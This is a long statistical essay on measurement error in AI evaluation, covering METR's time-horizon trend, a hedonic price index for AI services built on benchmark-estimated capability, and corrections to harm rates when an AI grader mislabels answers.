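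These corrections don't make the suite representative of ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the graph as a sign that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear scoring or a changing environment. The average score was 3.2, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. A horizon of 27 hours on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence about work that needs the kind of judgement used in designing evaluations.

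### One model's horizon and the growth rate

The interval for a single horizon can be very wide even when the growth rate is fairly well known. The upper end of Opus 4.6's interval is 12 times the lower end. In the original data, Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. Much of the error in a horizon comes from tasks that are unusually easy or hard for their length, which shift the estimates for all models in the same direction. A shared shift on the log scale moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

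ErnestScribbler calculates that a constant error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but leave the doubling time unchanged. Allowing for random error in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%, but resampling tasks already captures much of the scatter that independent timing errors cause. The main danger is therefore bias, which a wider interval doesn't remove.

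Classical error makes horizons appear to grow faster than they do if it stretches every distance from the average task by 1/ρ. The measured doubling time is then ρ times the true one, so with ρ at 0.9, a true doubling time of 7.8 months would be measured as 7 months. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kinniment and colleagues now report a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Error in the human times could produce that from a true doubling time of 7 months only if ρ were about 0.5, which seems much too low for tasks that range from seconds to days.

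The trend has also held through one change of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite, the estimated doubling time from 2019 to 2025 stayed at 196 days. This is a weaker check than it appears, because both trends use the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR hadn't rerun.

Growth between two models is much less certain. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of 12 hours, which implies a doubling every two months. If we use the noise-corrected 7.6 hours for Opus 4.6 and leave the Opus 4.5 estimate unchanged, the doubling time becomes four months.

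An error that changes steadily with task length would bias the long-run trend as well. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, but says that testing this would take data METR hasn't released. If METR did assign tasks this way, the recorded times of long tasks are too short relative to those of short tasks, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports. Errors in the trend's slope affect forecasts much more than errors in its level. Kwa and colleagues calculate, starting from OpenAI's o1, that halving every horizon would delay a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

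The growth rate also depends on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the length of the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The definition treats human failures as real limits on what people can do, so its accuracy depends on the quality of the failure data. The people METR timed had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half when measured by METR's method, and Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low.

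Nguyen and Fithian question whether a doubling of the time horizon means the same thing everywhere on the scale. They replaced the straight line between log human time and task difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all models. The curve predicted held-out results better and was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some models with horizons in the flat region, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

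Timing error may partly explain the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Differences in recorded time between such tasks may have little to do with how hard they are. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, and their estimates of the models' underlying ability, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's original log horizons. METR's graph may therefore show the models' ability on this set of tasks more accurately than it shows their time horizons in hours.

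## A price index for AI services, where estimated capability is an explanatory variable

METR and Epoch AI estimate capability for its own sake, but an economist may use it to calculate, for example, how fast AI services are getting cheaper. If a developer replaces a model with a better one at the same price, buyers get more for their money, but calculating how much more requires a measure of quality. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses capability estimated from benchmarks as that measure. The estimate is an explanatory variable in a regression, so error in it can bias the estimated fall in price, however many prices the economist collects.

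### Prices at constant capability

The simplest price index averages the monthly price changes of individual products. Economists call this a matched-model index, and it works badly when quality improves through new products. Suppose an AI model costs $3 per million tokens and its more capable successor launches at $3. If neither price changes afterwards, a matched-model index shows no fall in price.

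A hedonic index instead regresses price on quality and on the month. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages, and 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. There are both prices and scores for 500 models. The capability model is

logit(s_mk) = a_k(θ_m − d_k) + ε_mk

where s_mk is model m's score on benchmark k and logit(s_mk) is its log-odds. This is the familiar S-shaped curve with slope a_k and difficulty d_k, and with normal noise added on the log-odds scale. Ten anchor benchmarks, each with enough scores from before and after July 2024, link the older tests to the newer ones. Zhu fits the anchors first, then holds their slopes and difficulties fixed while estimating everything else.

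The price regression is

log p_et = α + βθ_e + δ_t + ε_et

where e is one model's listing with one provider and t is the month. The price gradient β is the rise in log price that goes with one more unit of capability. The month effect δ_t is the price level at constant capability, so its fall is the quality-adjusted fall in price. Because the gradient itself changes over time, Zhu re-estimates the regression in overlapping windows of 13 months and chains together the last monthly change from each. Within a window, the arithmetic of least squares gives

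change in δ = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, and their average capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations over the whole period. Because the average log price rose, the entire quality-adjusted fall comes from the second term, whose size depends on β.

In Zhu's preferred estimate, the price index fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. Matched-model indices fell by only 0.07 a year. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, mainly because of launches such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, so the annual rate is a poor basis for a forecast.

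An earlier version of the study included August 2026 and reported a fall of 0.73 a year. August was the only month whose prices came from live web pages, and the median price change from July to August was zero among models with prices in both months. Zhu dropped August after seeing its effect, which would normally be suspicious, but the change of source seems a good enough reason.

### How error in capability changes the fall in price

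Suppose average log price stays constant for a year, average capability rises by 1 unit, and the true gradient is 1. The quality-adjusted price then falls by 1.0 in logs, or 63%. Now suppose each model's capability is measured with classical error, and the reliability ratio among models on sale in the same month is 0.7. The errors roughly cancel in the monthly averages, so the analyst still finds a capability gain of about 1. But the estimated gradient shrinks to 0.7, so the measured price fall shrinks to 0.7 in logs, or 50%.

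Classical error therefore makes the fall in price look too small. Zhu compares three ways of treating the error.

The simplest approach is to use the point estimate as if it were the true capability. The regression then estimates a gradient of ρβ instead of the true gradient β, where ρ = τ²/(τ² + s²) is the reliability ratio, τ² is the variance of true capability among the models being compared, and s² is the error variance.

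Regression calibration replaces each estimate with the expected true value given that estimate:

θ̃_m = μ_m + ρ_m(θ̂_m − μ_m)

Here μ_m is the average capability of models comparable to model m, and ρ_m is the reliability calculated from model m's standard error. If a model scores far above its peers on very few benchmarks, its score is probably partly luck, so calibration moves its estimated capability towards their average. If all the errors have the same variance, calibration multiplies the covariance with price by ρ and the variance of estimated capability by ρ². The gradient is the covariance divided by the variance, so it rises from ρβ to the true value, β.

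Plausible values, a method from educational surveys, are random draws from each model's range of likely capabilities given its scores. Zhu makes 20 sets of draws, computes the index with each and averages the results. The draws use only benchmark scores, not prices.

| Treatment | Median gradient | Annual log fall | 95% interval | What the interval includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.59 to 1.19 | Sampling of prices |
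| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.43 to 1.07 | Sampling of prices |
| Plausible values | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.11 to 0.89 | Sampling of prices and error in capability |

The gradient is the change in log price for each standard deviation of capability.

### Why plausible values flatten the gradient

Zhu expected the draws to bias the gradient towards zero, and cited *Multiple imputation for missing data in epidemiological and clinical research* (Sterne, White and colleagues, 2009) for the general point that imputing a variable without using the outcome weakens the association between the two. Suppose two models have identical scores, but one costs twice as much. If buyers pay for capability, the more expensive model is probably more capable. Draws that ignore price give both models the same distribution of capability, which weakens the estimated relationship between price and capability.

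The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Zhu fits the capability model by maximum likelihood, so the draws presumably scatter around the point estimate with variance s². Since the point estimate already contains an error with that variance, each draw contains the error twice:

gradient from plausible values = β × τ²/(τ² + 2s²)

With τ² = 0.7 and s² = 0.3, this is 0.54, compared with 0.7 for the point estimate. In Zhu's data, the gradient under plausible values is typically 0.61 times the gradient at the point estimate.

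That is more shrinkage than the typical model's error can explain. The median standard error is 0.135, and the study's smallest estimate of τ² is 0.275. With these values, the formula gives a ratio of 0.94. A ratio of 0.61 would require an error variance about 1.8 times τ². But standard errors run as high as 3.3, so a few badly measured models probably cause most of the shrinkage. Repeating the analysis without them would help check this.

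The usual remedy is to include the outcome, here price, when making the draws (Kontopantelis, White and colleagues, 2017, *Outcome-sensitive multiple imputation*). Using price to estimate capability, and then capability to explain price, is the right procedure for random draws if the model that produces them contains the same price equation, even though it looks circular. A statistical agency might still be reluctant to publish a quality measure that depends on prices.

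Zhu chose plausible values in advance and describes the result as conservative. That description is fair if the question is whether prices fell faster than matched-model indices show. But the method has a known bias towards zero, which makes it a strange choice for the headline estimate of how much prices fell.

### Why calibration lowers it too

If the errors were classical, calibration should have raised the gradient above 1.00. Instead it lowered it to 0.82, and Zhu doesn't explain why.

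One version of the calibration moves every model's capability estimate towards a single global average. If all the standard errors were equal, this would only change the unit and origin of the capability scale. The gradient would rise by a factor of 1/ρ, the capability gain would shrink by a factor of ρ, and the fall in price would stay at 0.89. The fall was instead 0.63, so the whole difference must come from the unequal standard errors.

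*Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression* (Chen, Gu and Kwon, 2025) studies this problem in research on teachers, where economists often regress pupils' later outcomes on calibrated estimates of teaching quality. It shows that the method is reliable only if the precision of an estimate is unrelated to both the true quality and the outcome. In one of the paper's simulations, precision was only weakly related to the outcome, yet the method's mean squared error was about 78 times that of a simpler correction. Zhu's data clearly violate the condition. The median standard error falls from 0.187 among the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 among the strongest fifth, because people test the leading models on more benchmarks.

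The global average also ignores the month, which is a covariate here. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which covers research on diet, advises including all important covariates in the calibration. As the equal-error case shows, calibration that ignores the month can't correct any of the attenuation in the price index.

Zhu's main version moves each model's estimated capability towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month. This is better, but it requires price to depend on capability and the current month, not on launch date. That is doubtful, because the study found that older models kept their prices while newer ones offered more capability for about the same money, which makes older models expensive for what they can do. Calibration shrinks the differences between models launched in the same month, so differences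 between older and newer models get more weight. Price probably rises much less with capability across launch dates than among models launched in the same month, which may be why the gradient fell.

Chen and colleagues recommend the simpler correction:

β = Cov(Y, W) / (Var(W) − average s²)

where Y is the log price and W is the estimated capability, both measured from their monthly averages in this application. It does not require precision to be unrelated to anything. They also prove that, without stronger assumptions, every well-behaved estimator gives the same answer as this one in large samples. It does need accurate standard errors, and it becomes unstable if the average error variance is close to Var(W). Zhu has released the data, so anyone can try it.

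### What the intervals leave out

All three intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples listings 4,000 times. When the regression uses the point estimate of capability, that estimate stays fixed across resamples, so the interval reflects only chance variation in which listings were sampled. The calibration interval has the same limitation because Zhu calibrates only once, before resampling. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, a guide for studies of radiation and other environmental exposures, lists adjusting the variance for the calibration as the last of its three steps. Omitting that step makes the interval too narrow.

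With plausible values, the spread between the 20 sets of draws adds uncertainty about capability. The combined variance is

W̄ + (1 + 1/20)B

where W̄ is the average variance within a set of draws and B is the variance between sets. In the earlier version of the study, capability error contributed a median of only 4.9% of the variance of a monthly movement. This does not mean that it hardly matters. Much of its effect is to pull the centre of the interval towards zero, and a variance does not measure that. If the true fall were 1.0 a year, an interval as wide as Zhu's but centred on average at 0.51 would contain it only about 31% of the time.

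The bootstrap also treats two listings of the same model as independent, although they share the error in that model's estimated capability. With about 1.4 listings per model, this probably matters less than the choice of treatment. Uncertainty about the anchors' slopes and difficulties is probably missing too, since the second stage of the capability fit treats them as known.

### The audit of the anchors

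A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions will score higher than its capability warrants. The error from this contamination is nonclassical. It tends to be larger for later models, which have had more chances to see the questions, so it doesn't cancel when we average the models on sale in a month.

Zhu tested for it by asking whether a benchmark is easier or harder for later models of the same estimated capability:

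logit(s_mk) = a_k(θ_m − d_k − γ_k c_m) + ε_mk

Here c_m marks the later group of models. If γ_k is zero, the benchmark works the same way for both groups. The test also allows for distortion near the benchmark's ceiling, which could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between the groups.

The planned main test compared models from before and after each benchmark's publication. It could not be run for seven of the ten anchors, because nearly every model in the data is newer than those benchmarks. A second test, which could be run for nine anchors, grouped models by calendar year. Six of these anchors behaved differently across the groups: MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC, HellaSwag, GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and GPQA Diamond.

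These results are consistent with contamination but are far from proof of it. Models from different years differ in many other ways, including how developers train them to answer multiple-choice questions. The published results are p-values, which don't show how large the shift was or whether the benchmark became easier or harder. The test also can't detect contamination that raises scores on all the anchors equally, because that increase would appear in the fit as higher capability.

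The four anchors that passed aren't clearly sound either. Three of them failed the planned main test, which couldn't be applied to any of the other anchors. The fourth, MATH Level 5, is the only one of the ten that neither test flagged, and only one of the tests could be applied to it.

Zhu then refitted the capability scale without the six flagged anchors. The new ranking of models correlated at 0.998 with the old one, but the estimated annual price decline shrank from 0.89 to 0.38 with the point estimate (95% interval 0.04 to 0.72), from 0.75 to 0.35 with calibration (−0.001 to 0.71), and from 0.51 to 0.34 with plausible values (−0.17 to 0.79).

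The old and new intervals for the point estimate overlap, but the two rates share much of their error. The 95% interval for the drop of 0.51 is 0.30 to 0.74. For plausible values, the interval for the change includes zero.

Without the six flagged anchor benchmarks, the capability gain rose slightly, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations, while the median gradient fell by about half, from 1.00 to 0.48. If contamination had simply inflated the newer models' scores, we might expect the gain to shrink. Comparing the gains isn't decisive, because each is measured in its own scale's standard deviations, which would hide a uniform stretch of the scale. Still, the index depends heavily on these six benchmarks, whether or not contamination is the reason.

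### A valid ranking and a valid scale

This example shows how the price index can change so much when the ranking doesn't. In January, model A costs $1 per million tokens and model B costs $3. In February, model C becomes available for $3.

| | Capability on scale 1 | Capability on scale 2 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | $3 |
| C | 2 | 1.2 | $3 |

On both scales, January's prices triple with each unit of capability. On Scale 1, C's capability would have cost $9 in January, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 67%. On Scale 2, it would have cost $3.74, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 20%. The scales rank the models identically, so their rank correlation is 1.

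Multiplying every capability by the same number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the index, but stretching one part of the scale more than another does, because the regression uses the distances between models. Zhu's two scales give opposite trends in the gradient. Between the first and last windows, it drops from 1.24 to 0.63 with all ten anchors, but rises from 0.27 to 0.49 without the six flagged ones.

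Most of the evidence people offer for a capability scale is about how well it ranks models. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 504 models, and of 0.70 with human preferences on the LMArena leaderboard across 69 models. Both scales in the example would pass such checks equally well.

A buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model needs only a ranking of models by capability, because the lowest price among models at least as capable as a fixed reference model doesn't depend on how far apart the models are. An index for the whole market needs those distances. Zhu found that the log of the lowest price fell by 0.46 a year among models above the January 2025 median capability, and by 0.84 among those above the 75th percentile. The first figure was the same in all 20 sets of plausible values, but the second ranged from 0.22 to 1.45 because errors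 in estimated capability can move a cheap model across the threshold.

Neither approach measures the cost of completing a task, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same one. Zhu tried to estimate the price per completed task, but the results were inconclusive. The token counts came from a single period in the summer of 2026, and every interval for the annual change included zero.

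### A second group of benchmarks as an instrument

Econometrics has other ways to handle the noise, and some of them don't need a standard error for each model. Suppose an analyst divides the benchmarks into two groups and estimates capability separately from each:

W₁ = θ + u₁

W₂ = λθ + u₂

The analyst uses W₁ as the explanatory variable and W₂ as its instrument, meaning a variable that is related to true capability but not to the error in W₁ or to anything else that affects price. If the log price is Y = βθ + v, then

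Cov(Y, W₂) / Cov(W₁, W₂) = βλVar(θ) / (λVar(θ)) = β

The errors drop out of both covariances, and W₂ can be in any unit.

Suppose 500 models are on sale in the same month, with β = 1, Var(θ) = 1, Var(v) = 0.5, λ = 1 and an error variance of 0.5 in each estimate. An ordinary regression on W₁ gives a gradient of about 1/1.5 = 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.73. The instrumental-variable estimate is about 1/1 = 1.00, with a wider interval, from 0.89 to 1.11, but only this interval contains the true β.

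Now suppose contamination shared by both groups of benchmarks contributes 0.3 to each error variance. An ordinary regression still gives 0.67, because the total error in W₁ is the same. But Cov(W₁, W₂) is now 1.3, so the instrumental-variable estimate is 1/1.3 = 0.77. Its 95% interval is typically about 0.69 to 0.85 and almost never contains the true gradient. If contamination accounts for all the error, both methods give 0.67, and an analyst could easily mistake that agreement for evidence that capability is measured without error.

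Contamination may also be related to price. If buyers trust the inflated scores and each unit of contamination raises log price by 0.5, the instrument gives an estimate of 0.88 instead of 0.77. If more contaminated models tend to be cheaper, with log price falling by 0.5 per unit, the estimate is 0.65. The analyst can't tell from W₁, W₂ and prices which case applies.

The choice of groups therefore matters more than the formula. Developers themselves reported 40% of the anchor scores in Zhu's data, so an analyst might put those in one group and independent evaluators' scores in the other. That would help with selective reporting but not with contamination, since a model that has memorised the answers will do well whoever runs the test. Benchmarks with private questions written after the models were trained would make a better instrument. Even a perfect instrument removes only noise. If W₁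 has the wrong spacing, its error depends on θ and the method no longer recovers β.

It is also arbitrary which group serves as the instrument. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, use both. Their method stacks two copies of the data, with W₁ as the explanatory variable and W₂ as the instrument in one copy, and the reverse in the other. When both estimates are in the same unit and equally noisy, it amounts to

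β = [Cov(Y, W₁) + Cov(Y, W₂)] / (2 Cov(W₁, W₂))

In the example without contamination, this makes the interval about 13% narrower. The standard errors have to allow for each model appearing twice. When Gillen and colleagues applied their methods to repeated surveys of Caltech students, the results of three classic experiments changed substantially. Their method has the same weakness as the ordinary instrument, because shared contamination also enters its denominator.

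### Bounds from reverse regression

An analyst with only one capability estimate and no standard errors can still bound the gradient, using an idea that the economist Ragnar Frisch published in 1934. With classical error and a positive β, an ordinary regression gives a gradient that is too small. Regressing capability on price and inverting the slope gives one that is too large:

Var(Y) / Cov(Y, W) = β + Var(v) / (βVar(θ))

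In the example, Var(Y) is 1.5 and the covariance is 1, so the true gradient lies between 0.67 and 1.5. Every value in between fits the variances and the covariance equally well.

The lower limit divided by the upper limit equals R², the share of the variance in log price that capability explains. If capability explained only a fifth of that variance within a month, the upper limit would be five times the lower one. With Zhu's point-estimate figures, the annual fall in price could then be anywhere from 59% to about 99%.

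The lower limit is more informative. If the error were classical, the true fall would be at least the point-estimate rate of 0.89, apart from sampling error. Zhu's other two rates, 0.75 and 0.51, are lower than that. Anyone who prefers one of them as an estimate of the true fall would need to argue that the error is not classical, and then explain why the correction still works.

Steven Klepper and Edward Leamer extended the bounds in 1984 to regressions with several noisy explanatory variables. Suppose price depends on coding skill and scientific knowledge, both measured with error. The analyst runs three regressions, using price, coding and science in turn as the outcome, and rearranges each into an equation for price. If the coefficients have the same signs in all three equations, the true pair of coefficients lies inside the triangle whose corners are the three estimated pairs. If the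 signs disagree, the possible values are unbounded without further assumptions. The signs could well disagree here, because coding and science scores are strongly correlated.

The shape of the data's distribution can narrow these bounds to a single value. Variances and covariances describe a normal distribution completely, but a skewed distribution contains more information. *Identification and Estimation of Errors-in-Variables Using Nonnormality of the Unobserved Regressors* (Ben-Moshe, 2014) simulates 1,000 observations with two noisy, skewed explanatory variables whose true coefficients are 1. Ordinary regression gave an average estimate of 0.78 with a standard error of 0.03. An estimator that uses the whole shape of the distribution gave 1.00 with a standard error of 0.10. Ben-Moshe also proves that the coefficients are no longer identified if the errors can depend on the true values,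 so this method would also fail under contamination.

### A correction for moderate error

These methods assume that log price rises in a straight line with capability. It may not, since buyers might pay a large premium for the very best model and little for differences further down. Evdokimov and Zeleneev (2016), in *Simple Estimation of Semiparametric Models with Measurement Errors*, offer a correction that also works for curves. An estimator usually comes from a condition E[g(θ)] = 0, which would hold if the analyst could observe θ. With a noisy W = θ + u in its place, a Taylor expansion gives

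E[g(W)] ≈ E[g(θ)] + ½Var(u) E[g″(θ)]

The last term is the bias, so the method subtracts an estimate of it. For a straight line through the origin, g(W) = W(Y − βW) and its second derivative is −2β. The corrected condition then gives

β = E[WY] / (E[W²] − Var(u))

which is the same correction that Chen and colleagues recommend. For a curve, the formula is longer but the principle is the same. The analyst doesn't need to know Var(u) in advance, because the method can estimate it together with β from an instrument.

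In some of Evdokimov and Zeleneev's simulations, the uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true parameter value, while the corrected ones had about the right coverage. But the correction relies on an approximation that assumes moderate measurement error, and they don't expect it to work well when the error's standard deviation exceeds that of the true variable. In the studies they cite on earnings, hours worked and years of education, the error's standard deviation is between 0.29 and 0.77 times that of the true variable.

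The typical model in Zhu's data is well within the limit. Its standard error is 0.135, about a quarter of the standard deviation of capability among models launched in the same month (about 0.52). The worst-measured models are far outside the limit. An analyst could drop every model with a standard error above 0.5, but leading models have the most benchmark scores, so they would be overrepresented in the remaining sample. The corrected gradient would then describe leading models better than it describes the cheaper models, whose launches caused much of the fall in price.

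## The rate of harmful answers when the grader makes mistakes

A harm rate is the share of a model's answers that are harmful. Unlike a price index, it doesn't need a scale of capability, but someone still has to label the answers. When there are thousands of them, another AI model, called a grader or judge, usually does the labeling, and its mistakes bias the measured rate.

The error in a yes-or-no label depends on the truth, because the grader can only score a harmful answer too low or a harmless one too high. The error therefore can't be classical, and methods for continuous proxies, such as Kotlarski's identity, don't apply directly. Yes-or-no labels have simpler corrections.

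### Correcting the flagged share

The grader's sensitivity, Se, is the chance that it flags a harmful answer. Its specificity, Sp, is the chance that it passes a harmless one, so 1 − Sp is its false-positive rate. If π is the true share of harmful answers, the share that the grader flags is

f = π Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives

π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders.

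Suppose a grader with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.97 flags 100 of 2,000 answers, or 5%. The corrected rate of harmful answers is (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03), or 2.6%, which is about 52 answers. The grader flags about 42 of these and about 58 harmless answers, so most of its flags are false even though it labels about 97% of all answers correctly.

With these error rates, the flagged share is too high on average whenever the true rate is below 13%. The problem gets worse as harmful answers get rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a true rate of 0.1%, where a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false.

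The usual 95% interval for the flagged share is about 4% to 6%, which excludes the corrected rate. The corrected rate is also much less certain than that interval suggests. If the specificity of 0.97 comes from a check on only 200 harmless answers, six of which the grader flagged, the ordinary interval for the false-positive rate is 0.6% to 5.4%. The corrected rate is 5.5% at the lower end of that interval and zero at the upper end, where false positives could account for every flag. Exact binomial limits give a similar range for the corrected rate, from zero to 4.9%.

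That range treats the sensitivity and the flagged share as known. Lee and colleagues account for all three sources of uncertainty:

Var(π̂) ≈ [ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people labelled to check the grader. With m₀ = 200 and m₁ = 50, the paper's interval, which includes some small-sample adjustments, runs from 0% to 5.6%. The specificity term makes up 84% of the numerator, so grading more test answers would barely narrow the interval. Checking specificity on 2,000 harmless answers would narrow it to about 1% to 4%.

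The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to harm. When J could be zero, the correction has the same problem as dividing by an uncertain slope, and a valid confidence set may include every rate from 0% to 100%.

### When the grader flags nothing

Now suppose the grader flags none of 3,000 answers. If it never missed a harmful answer, the 95% upper limit on the rate would solve

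(1 − π)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives 0.1%. This is close to 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful answers, the flagged share is at least 0.8π, so the limit rises to 0.1%/0.8 = 0.125%. Specificity doesn't matter here, because false positives can only add flags.

The grader's sensitivity is itself an estimate. If the grader caught 40 of 50 known harmful answers, its sensitivity could be as low as 66%. Splitting the 5% error rate equally between the two unknowns gives an upper limit of 0.19% on the rate of harmful answers.

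A bigger worry is that the 50 known cases may be more blatant than the harmful answers this model would give. If the grader catches only 10% of subtly harmful answers, the limit on their rate is 1%. The calculation also assumes 3,000 independent answers. If they are instead ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and each prompt produces harm either always or never, the limit is 1% even with a perfect grader. In a service that gives a million answers a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 harmful answers a day.

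### A random sample with human labels

An evaluator can avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity by asking people to label a random sample of the answers under test. Let H be 1 if people judge an answer harmful and F be 1 if the grader flags it. The estimate is

π̂ = (average H in the sample) + λ × (average F over all answers − average F in the sample)

Suppose people label 500 of the 2,000 answers and find 13 harmful, or 2.6%. The grader flagged 5.6% of this sample but 5.0% of all the answers, so the sample probably contains a slightly higher share of harmful answers than the full set. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to 2.0% with λ = 1 and to 2.4% with λ = 0.41.

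This works even with a poor grader. Because the sample is random, the average F in the sample has the same expected value as the average F over all answers, whatever causes the grader to flag an answer. So for any fixed λ, the estimate equals the true rate on average. If the flags are unrelated to harm, the best λ is zero and the estimate is the average human label.

The version with λ = 1 is called prediction-powered inference, and a refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to reduce the variance. The lecture *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) traces the idea back to econometric work of the 1990s on errors in reported earnings. The review *The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) explains that the evaluator learns about the errors from the design of the sample and needs no assumption about how the AI model behaves.

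The estimate may still be imprecise. With the error rates of the running example, 500 human labels give these standard errors for the rate among answers of this kind:

| Use of the 500 human labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Average them and ignore the grader | 0.71 points |
| Correct with λ = 1 | 0.80 points |
| Correct with the best λ, 0.41 | 0.62 points |
| Label all 100 flagged answers and 400 random unflagged ones | 0.47 points |

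With λ = 1, the correction is worse than ignoring the grader, because the grader's many false positives add more noise than its correct flags remove. Choosing which answers to label helps much more. If people label all 100 flagged answers and 400 of the 1,900 unflagged ones, and find 42 harmful answers in the first group and 2 in the second, each of those 2 stands for 1,900/400 = 4.75 answers. The estimate is then (42 + 9.5)/2,000, or 2.6%. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) describes the general form, which divides each correction by the answer's chance of being labelled. The evaluator must know that chance, and it must be above zero for every answer, because harm that the grader missed can't be estimated from the flagged answers alone.

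All of these methods treat the human label as the truth. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a human label for something like toxicity is itself a proxy for a latent construct. People also make mistakes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) reanalyses 1,000 responses that experts had classified as toxic or not. Three individual human annotators agreed with the experts on 84% to 86% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed on 82%. A sample labelled by one such annotator would mostly replace the grader's errors with the annotator's. For rare harm, it is probably worth having several people review each label, even if that means fewer labels.

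### Reusing a grader's error rates

Lee and colleagues tested their interval on simulated data with a grader of sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, using 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels. They estimated the share of correct answers, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful ones. Coverage was close to 95% at every true rate, while intervals based on the grader's raw verdicts had almost no coverage except at a few rates. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to predict which of two chatbots' answers people preferred on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on such pairs. Coverage for six chatbots was between 95% and 99%, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

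None of the seven graders tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat a plain average of the same number of human labels, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The corrected estimate compares even less favorably when harmful answers are rare. In the running example, even with unlimited AI grading, the variance of the corrected (Rogan–Gladen) estimate is about 2.2 times that of the plain average of the same human labels. The correction is therefore mainly useful when an evaluator can measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them for many models.

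Reusing a grader's error rates from one model on another is risky, because those rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. Suppose a second model also gives harmful answers 2.6% of the time, but it discusses dangers at greater length, so the grader's specificity on its answers is 0.95. The grader will flag 6.9% of them. An evaluator who corrects that figure with the first model's error rates will get 5.1%, and the second model will look about twice as harmful as the first.

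Fiedler (2026) studied this problem for accuracy comparisons in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. In simulations with weak graders, PPI++ kept its coverage near 95% because it used fresh human labels for each model. The Rogan–Gladen intervals with shared error rates had lower coverage, and they did worse than no correction when the grader's J differed by 0.3 between the two models. On real biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the same grader had a J of 0.18 for Google's Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. One comparison in the study gave a confident answer with the wrong sign. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, which requires some human labels for each and so saves less human labeling.

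A different problem arises when the rate of harm changes between tests. Suppose the human labels come from an earlier test in which people were trying to provoke the model, and 20% of the answers were harmful. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both tests, the Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 2.6%. But 87% of the flags were correct in the earlier test, compared with 42% in the new one. An evaluator who assumes that flagged and unflagged answers are each as likely to be harmful in the new test as in the earlier one will estimate a rate of 9.0%. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 will give 6.6%, because its labels are not a random sample of the answers under test.

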